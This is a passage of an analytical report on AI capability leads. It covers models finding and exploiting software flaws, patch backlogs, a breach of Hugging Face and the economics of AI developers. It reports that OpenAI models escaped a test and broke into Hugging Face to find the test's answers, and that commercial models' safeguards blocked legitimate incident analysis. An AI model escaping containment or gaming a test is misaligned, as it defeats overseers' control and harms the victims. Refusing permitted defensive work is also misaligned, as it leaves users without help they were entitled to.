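| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C | Yes |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D | No |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 |

The six models that were run three times each raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain serious flaws. A model that caught all 10 but flagged two thirds of the sound functions would report about 6,670, and only one report in 667 would be right. The false alarm rate across a whole program would probably be much lower than in the test, because a repaired function looks a lot like a flawed one and the prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws. But even at 1%, false reports would outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

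Running the same model again wouldn't always help, because three of the models were wrong about the repaired code every time. A different model might help, but even GPT-OSS-120b, the most reliable on the repaired code, misjudged the harmless Java code.

AISLE uses "small" loosely. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and every model whose total size Fort gives has at least 20 billion. All eight are language models, and most are general-purpose. The experiment is therefore evidence that some of this work doesn't need the leading language model, but not that a task-specific network could do it.

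### Searching a whole operating system

The obvious objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part by choosing the function, since an error is far easier to spot in a page of code than in an entire operating system. Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve alone. He replies that a good scaffold handles this step by dividing the code into pieces and giving each to a model with some context, and that Anthropic's own scaffold works in much the same way.

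Reading 100 million tokens of code once costs $11 with GPT-OSS-20b and $2,500 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic priced at $25 per million tokens. A defender could have the cheaper model read the code many times and still spend less, as long as something filters out the false alarms.

In *System Over Model*, Fort reports that AISLE tested this idea by writing a very simple scanner and running cheap models over the entire FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw without being told which function to check. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar puts the cost at under $100 and describes repeating the search on about 50 files with GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result.

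All of these searchers knew the flaw was there, so they could tell when a scan had worked. Searching for unknown flaws is a better test. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) is a researcher's account of finding such flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. In his scaffold, one model keeps a journal of what the others have tried and chooses which specialised agent to run next.

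AISLE also points to curl, a data-transfer program that security researchers have searched unusually thoroughly. Mythos found one minor flaw in it, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Fort says AISLE's system later found six. That result is impressive, but it covers only one program, and the two searches may have cost very different amounts. Fort also cites a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, that ranks AISLE above Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the total number of catalogued flaws, but AISLE had been searching since mid-2025, well before Glasswing began.

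Even the sharp rise in discoveries after April doesn't show how much better Mythos is at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted serious flaws in the products of 21 organisations and found 262% more in May than the 2025 average. But the partners had just received a great deal of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount.

The newest evidence suggests that better models still find more flaws. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and an engineer at Mozilla said that it roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found in the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Anthropic also quotes an unnamed security firm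 that said one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it tried, which means that at least one other model had found each of the rest.

### Writing the exploit

Model quality matters more for turning a flaw into a working attack than for finding one. AISLE told seven of its models about FreeBSD's defences and asked how to exploit the flaw. All seven gave sensible answers, but none produced the inventive step Mythos had needed to get its attack working. Some suggested alternatives, which AISLE never ran. Fort grants that this may be where Mythos is really different, and in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* he claims to match it only at finding flaws.

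Epoch AI reports results from a test by the security company Irregular in which a model must complete an entire operation. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the tasks, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. All five are large models from rich companies, so a small model would presumably do no better than Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark.

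Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders, because a model that can build a working attack can check whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. AISLE's models were weak at telling repaired code from flawed code, so a defender using them needs the scaffold or people to do more checking.

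### CyberPal and routine defence

Security teams spend much of their day reading and sorting reports. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon et al., 2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a set of four models of 4 to 20 billion parameters fine-tuned for such work. All the researchers work at IBM, which developed the models.

In one test, the model reads the description of a flaw and names the type of programming error behind it.

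| Size of CyberPal model | Score of the general-purpose version | Score of CyberPal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| 8 billion | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| 14 billion | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| 20 billion | 69.0% | 87.4% |

The 4-billion-parameter version slightly outscored a general model with 120 billion parameters, which got 80.0%. The largest CyberPal also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, and Google's security model, Sec-Gemini v1, although Sec-Gemini stayed ahead on multiple-choice questions about security threats. The fine-tuned model with 20 billion parameters scored less than two points higher than the one with 8 billion.

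The models CyberPal was compared with were already old by 2026, and the large general ones had not been fine-tuned for the task. The tests also don't cover finding unknown flaws in a large program, and the team deliberately avoided training the CyberPal models to attack. CyberPal shows that a small language model can be enough for sorting and explaining known threats, which is useful to a company that can't send its security records to an outside supplier.

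CyberPal's training still depended on a competent larger model, though it didn't have to be the best available. GPT-OSS-120b rewrote the example answers, following steps that human experts had approved. When the team used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick instead, the smallest CyberPal's average score across nine tests fell only from 72.7% to 72.3%.

### The queue for patches

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if someone fixes them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches by October, about 7% of the total. Only 33 organisations supplied figures,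 and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

At that pace of about 1,550 patches a month, repairing the 33,000 serious flaws would take 21 months, even if nobody worked on anything else. The pace may improve, and one patch can repair several flaws, but the queue is still growing.

Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, seem to be in more trouble. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of its findings, which listed 37,966 on November 9, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. Some projects may have made repairs that the record doesn't yet show. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about software flaws.

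Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are correct, while curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Both figures could be accurate, because a programming mistake can be real without being something an attacker can exploit. Someone who knows the program has to judge whether it is exploitable, so a model that produces more reports creates more work for reviewers. Better models could also write the patches, but maintainers would still have to review them and users would still have to install them.

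### A head start of a few months

Open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks in four to seven months. The figures on patches suggest that this is too little time to patch software everywhere, even if a well-run company can manage it. The head start is still useful because defenders can fix the worst flaws first, but it will end long before they finish patching.

A government with sole use of the best exploit-writing model could break into many foreign networks in a few months and keep whatever it stole. But each attack might reveal the flaw it used, and a patch would then close that route everywhere. To keep its advantage, the government would need a steady supply of new flaws, and rivals with slightly older models could find many of the same ones first. The advantage would be temporary, with some lasting effects. Mythos was tested on small networks without defenders, and the results don't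 suggest that its owner could disable a major power.

A lead in defence is also hard to keep from rivals, because when Microsoft or Apple fixes its software, customers in rival countries get the fix too. So far the expected wave of attacks hasn't appeared in the public record. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used, although the most capable attackers are the hardest to observe.

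### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. It then switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, ran it on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A few days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According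 to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models had escaped from a test and were looking for its answers.

An American company under attack from American frontier models therefore turned for help to a Chinese model several months behind them. For this job, permission to use a model mattered more than how advanced it was. But reading an attacker's records afterwards is easier than stopping the attack, and Hugging Face doesn't report whether a model that fits on a single graphics card would have been enough.

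Anthropic has since made access easier. On October 6 it merged Glasswing into a broader programme with three levels. The first level covers incident response and is open to security teams that pass Anthropic's checks. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version. A company that applies in advance could now probably use Claude for such an investigation. It would still have to send the attacker's records, and any passwords in them, to an outside supplier, because Anthropic doesn't let customers download its models.

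## Economic returns to firms and countries

A lead in language models could also make its holder richer, without a war or a cyberattack. The money might go to the company that develops the best model, to the firms that use it, or to the country where these companies operate. A gain for one isn't always a gain for the others. If several developers compete on price, for example, their customers, including those abroad, get most of the benefit.

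### Revenue and losses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times as much as the year before, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports, from the company's filing for a public share sale, that it took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI hasn't made such a filing public. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* bases its account of OpenAI's third quarter on investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw.

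| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17 |
| Anthropic, operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI, revenue | Not known | 6.7 | 10 |
| OpenAI, operating loss (adjusted) | Not known | −10.1 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's first-quarter loss can be calculated from the half-year loss in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) and the second-quarter profit in Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because loans that investors could convert into shares rose in value along with the company.

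News reports often give a "run rate" instead, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's had reached $81 billion by November, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's is less certain, because the company first told investors that its September run rate was close to $70 billion and later said it was almost $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes the lower figure to one unnamed person, who said the higher one came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting.

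Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon as part of its revenue. Those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025, and the cloud companies kept about 16% of the proceeds. If such sales still make up half, subtracting the cloud companies' cut would lower Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17 billion to $15.6 billion. Leaving out those sales altogether would lower it to $8.5 billion, which is less than OpenAI's.

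By its own accounts, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI had begun the year in first place, with a revenue run rate of $20 billion and the best-known product in the industry.

Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for its computers. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, or eleven years of revenue at November's rate. Only $70 billion is due before September 2027, and in June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the risk comes later. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* points out that many of the commitments run for years, while most customers pay only for what they use and can leave at any time. Suppliers will also take much of what Claude earns. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counts at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft,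 which rent computers to Anthropic and resell its models.

### Do buyers pay for the best model?

By September 2026, more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million with Anthropic over the previous year, nearly twice as many as in April, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Some of those customers had only just started a year earlier, so part of the increase is growth from almost nothing.

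Some buyers also appear to want cheaper models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% from the first quarter to the second but by 47% from the second to the third. The Straits Times links the slowdown to competition from OpenAI and to cheaper models, many of them Chinese. OpenAI has cut its prices to win customers. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two of its other models and is meant for repetitive work such as processing invoices, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

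Nobody knows what share of work open-weight and small models do. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers pays the developer nothing and doesn't have to tell anyone. Even when cheap models are sold as a service, revenue understates how much work they do. On some of the AI Security Institute's tests, a DeepSeek model was 45 times cheaper per completed task than Claude. If models that cheap did half of all tasks, they would collect only about 2% of the revenue.

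Most of the OpenRouter traffic that Raman and colleagues studied went to models close to the top. Traffic measures use rather than spending, however, and OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may not resemble a bank with a two-year contract.

### What the users get

The best evidence on users comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 months of records on 802 developers at one medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of code that a developer submits for checking before it joins the main program. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

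AI caused only part of this increase. To estimate its share, the team compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as pressure from management. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%, of which about 12 percentage points came when a developer first started using AI and the rest came with continued use.

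Even the 46% estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, and the keenest may have changed other habits at the same time. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

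The company was also an especially favourable setting for AI, with no limits on developers' AI spending. Spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Many large companies and governments run mainly on old code.

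Human review didn't keep up with the extra code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which is reassuring, but a count of pull requests is weak evidence of whether the new code was worth having.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much finished software developers released as well as how much code they wrote. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more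 finished versions.

The team also examined four large app marketplaces. Many more new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them, and the data can't separate the two. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

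Companies seem to be writing more software. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). This helps the firms that save money but hurts the software companies that lose sales.

In the same survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025, although large companies had expanded their use of AI agents considerably. That share could stay flat while the effect grew at firms that already had one, but the share reporting a significant effect of at least 5% of earnings was flat as well, at about 6%. The answers are opinions, because few managers can say how much profit they would have made without AI. McKinsey also sells advice on the subject.

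Respondents most often reported savings in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing. Companies have long used task-specific networks in these areas, for example to forecast demand and find faulty parts. The survey covers all kinds of AI, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from language models.

### Could a lead raise a country's growth for good?

Selling models alone adds little to a country's growth. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year, roughly a third of a percent of American output. A country would gain far more if its firms used the models to produce more, but foreign firms can usually buy the same models on the same day.

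Suppose AI raises output in two countries along the same path, but one country is six months behind. If AI adds 1% a year, the follower is about 0.5% poorer than the leader. If AI adds 30% a year, it is about 12% poorer. In both cases the two countries grow at the same rate. For the leader to keep growing faster, its lead in time must lengthen, its firms must use AI better, or growth must accelerate, as in Forethought's argument about outgrowing the world.

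Economists who study automation disagree about acceleration mainly because they disagree about bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort in making software. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which is low. Applying this to a whole economy, purely as an illustration, gives

output = (s × A^(−3) + (1 − s) × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where s is the share of the work that AI does, A is how productive it is at that work, and H is the human contribution to the rest. A, H and output all start at 1, and H stays there.

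| Share of work AI does | Output if AI becomes twice as productive | Ten times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 1.68 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 4.50 | 4.64 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | No limit |

The value of having the best model depends on how much work people still have to do. While people do half of the work, a country whose AI is ten times as productive is hardly richer than one whose AI is twice as productive. Once AI does 99% of the work, the first country is more than twice as rich as the second.

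These limits are too low if workers whose jobs AI takes over can move to the remaining ones. If all of them moved, the limit in the first row would rise from 1.26 to about 2.5. The elasticity may also differ outside software, and Demirer and colleagues warn against extending their estimates to other fields.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain a bottleneck for a long time. They distinguish between improving models, building products with them, and the slow process in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. They expect this last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption has to wait for evidence of safety. Many skills also have to be learned on the job, no faster than real-world work allows. On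 this view, a few months' lead in building better models matters little.

Those who expect faster growth reply that firms wouldn't need to reorganize around AI that could do a whole job. A firm could give the AI an account and a list of tasks, as it would a remote worker. New firms staffed mostly by AI could then take customers from slower ones, so faster growth wouldn't depend on persuading old firms to change.

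Narayanan and Kapoor argue that jobs include much that nobody has written down, and that firms and regulators will want people to supervise the AI and answer for its mistakes. Supervision would then become a larger part of human work as AI takes over tasks. This suggests that s in the table would stay well below 100%, because people would choose to keep it there. Competition between countries would make that choice harder to sustain if a rival was willing to do without the supervision.

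People have adopted AI coding tools quickly, but the results have so far been slower to appear. *Agentic Much?* (2026) finds traces of coding agents in about 16–23% of 129,134 GitHub projects, only months after such agents became common. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* reports that AI helped write around a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. It values the benefit at $23 billion or more a year, about 4% of the $600 billion that American firms spend on wages for coding. Experienced developers got nearly all of the productivity gain.

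Use has also spread well beyond software companies. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. But $100,000 is less than a company of that size spends on one senior employee.

In August 2025 China's State Council published an "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services. The plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials could meet such targets with software that people install and rarely use. He and colleagues also found that a target from management had little effect until developers had spent months with the tools. But if Jeffrey Ding is right that a country gains most by spreading a technology widely, the goal is sensible, and China's cheap open-weight models are well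 suited to it.

### Invoices and long projects

The return on a lead also depends on which tasks customers most want done. Once a cheap model reads invoices correctly, for example, a better one adds nothing, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. If most of the commercial value of AI lies in tasks like this, developers will struggle to recover their training costs, and the gains will go to firms and countries that put cheap models to use. In that case, a country whose models are six months behind would lose very little.

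Long tasks are different because a small improvement can be worth more than the model costs. Suppose a software developer costs an employer $15,000 a month, and the best model raises the developer's useful output by 46% while a cheaper one raises it by 40%. The difference is worth $900 a month, slightly more than the $856 that the company in He and colleagues' study was spending in total. An employer who believed these estimates would pay for the best model even if the cheaper one were free.

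The case for the better model is weaker if most of the extra code is never released to customers. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases rose by only a sixth as much as saved changes did. At that rate, the better model is worth an extra $150 a month, and a model at half the price would save the employer $428. About 20% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey said that running costs had limited their use of AI.

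Anthropic's growth owes a lot to Claude Code, which suggests many buyers currently put a high value on long programming tasks. It is less clear whether they need the best model for these tasks. Demirer and colleagues report that the gains from AI tools follow the timing of major model releases. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use, because a made-up release date in August 2025 showed as large an effect as the real ones.

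Today's long tasks also become routine once cheaper models learn to do them, which has recently taken months. A developer can keep charging high prices only if customers have even longer or harder work for its models. Some work, such as payroll and tax returns, won't get longer or harder as models improve. Drug development and maintaining large software programs could use much more ability than any current model has, and a country that could buy only last year's models would fall behind in those fields first.
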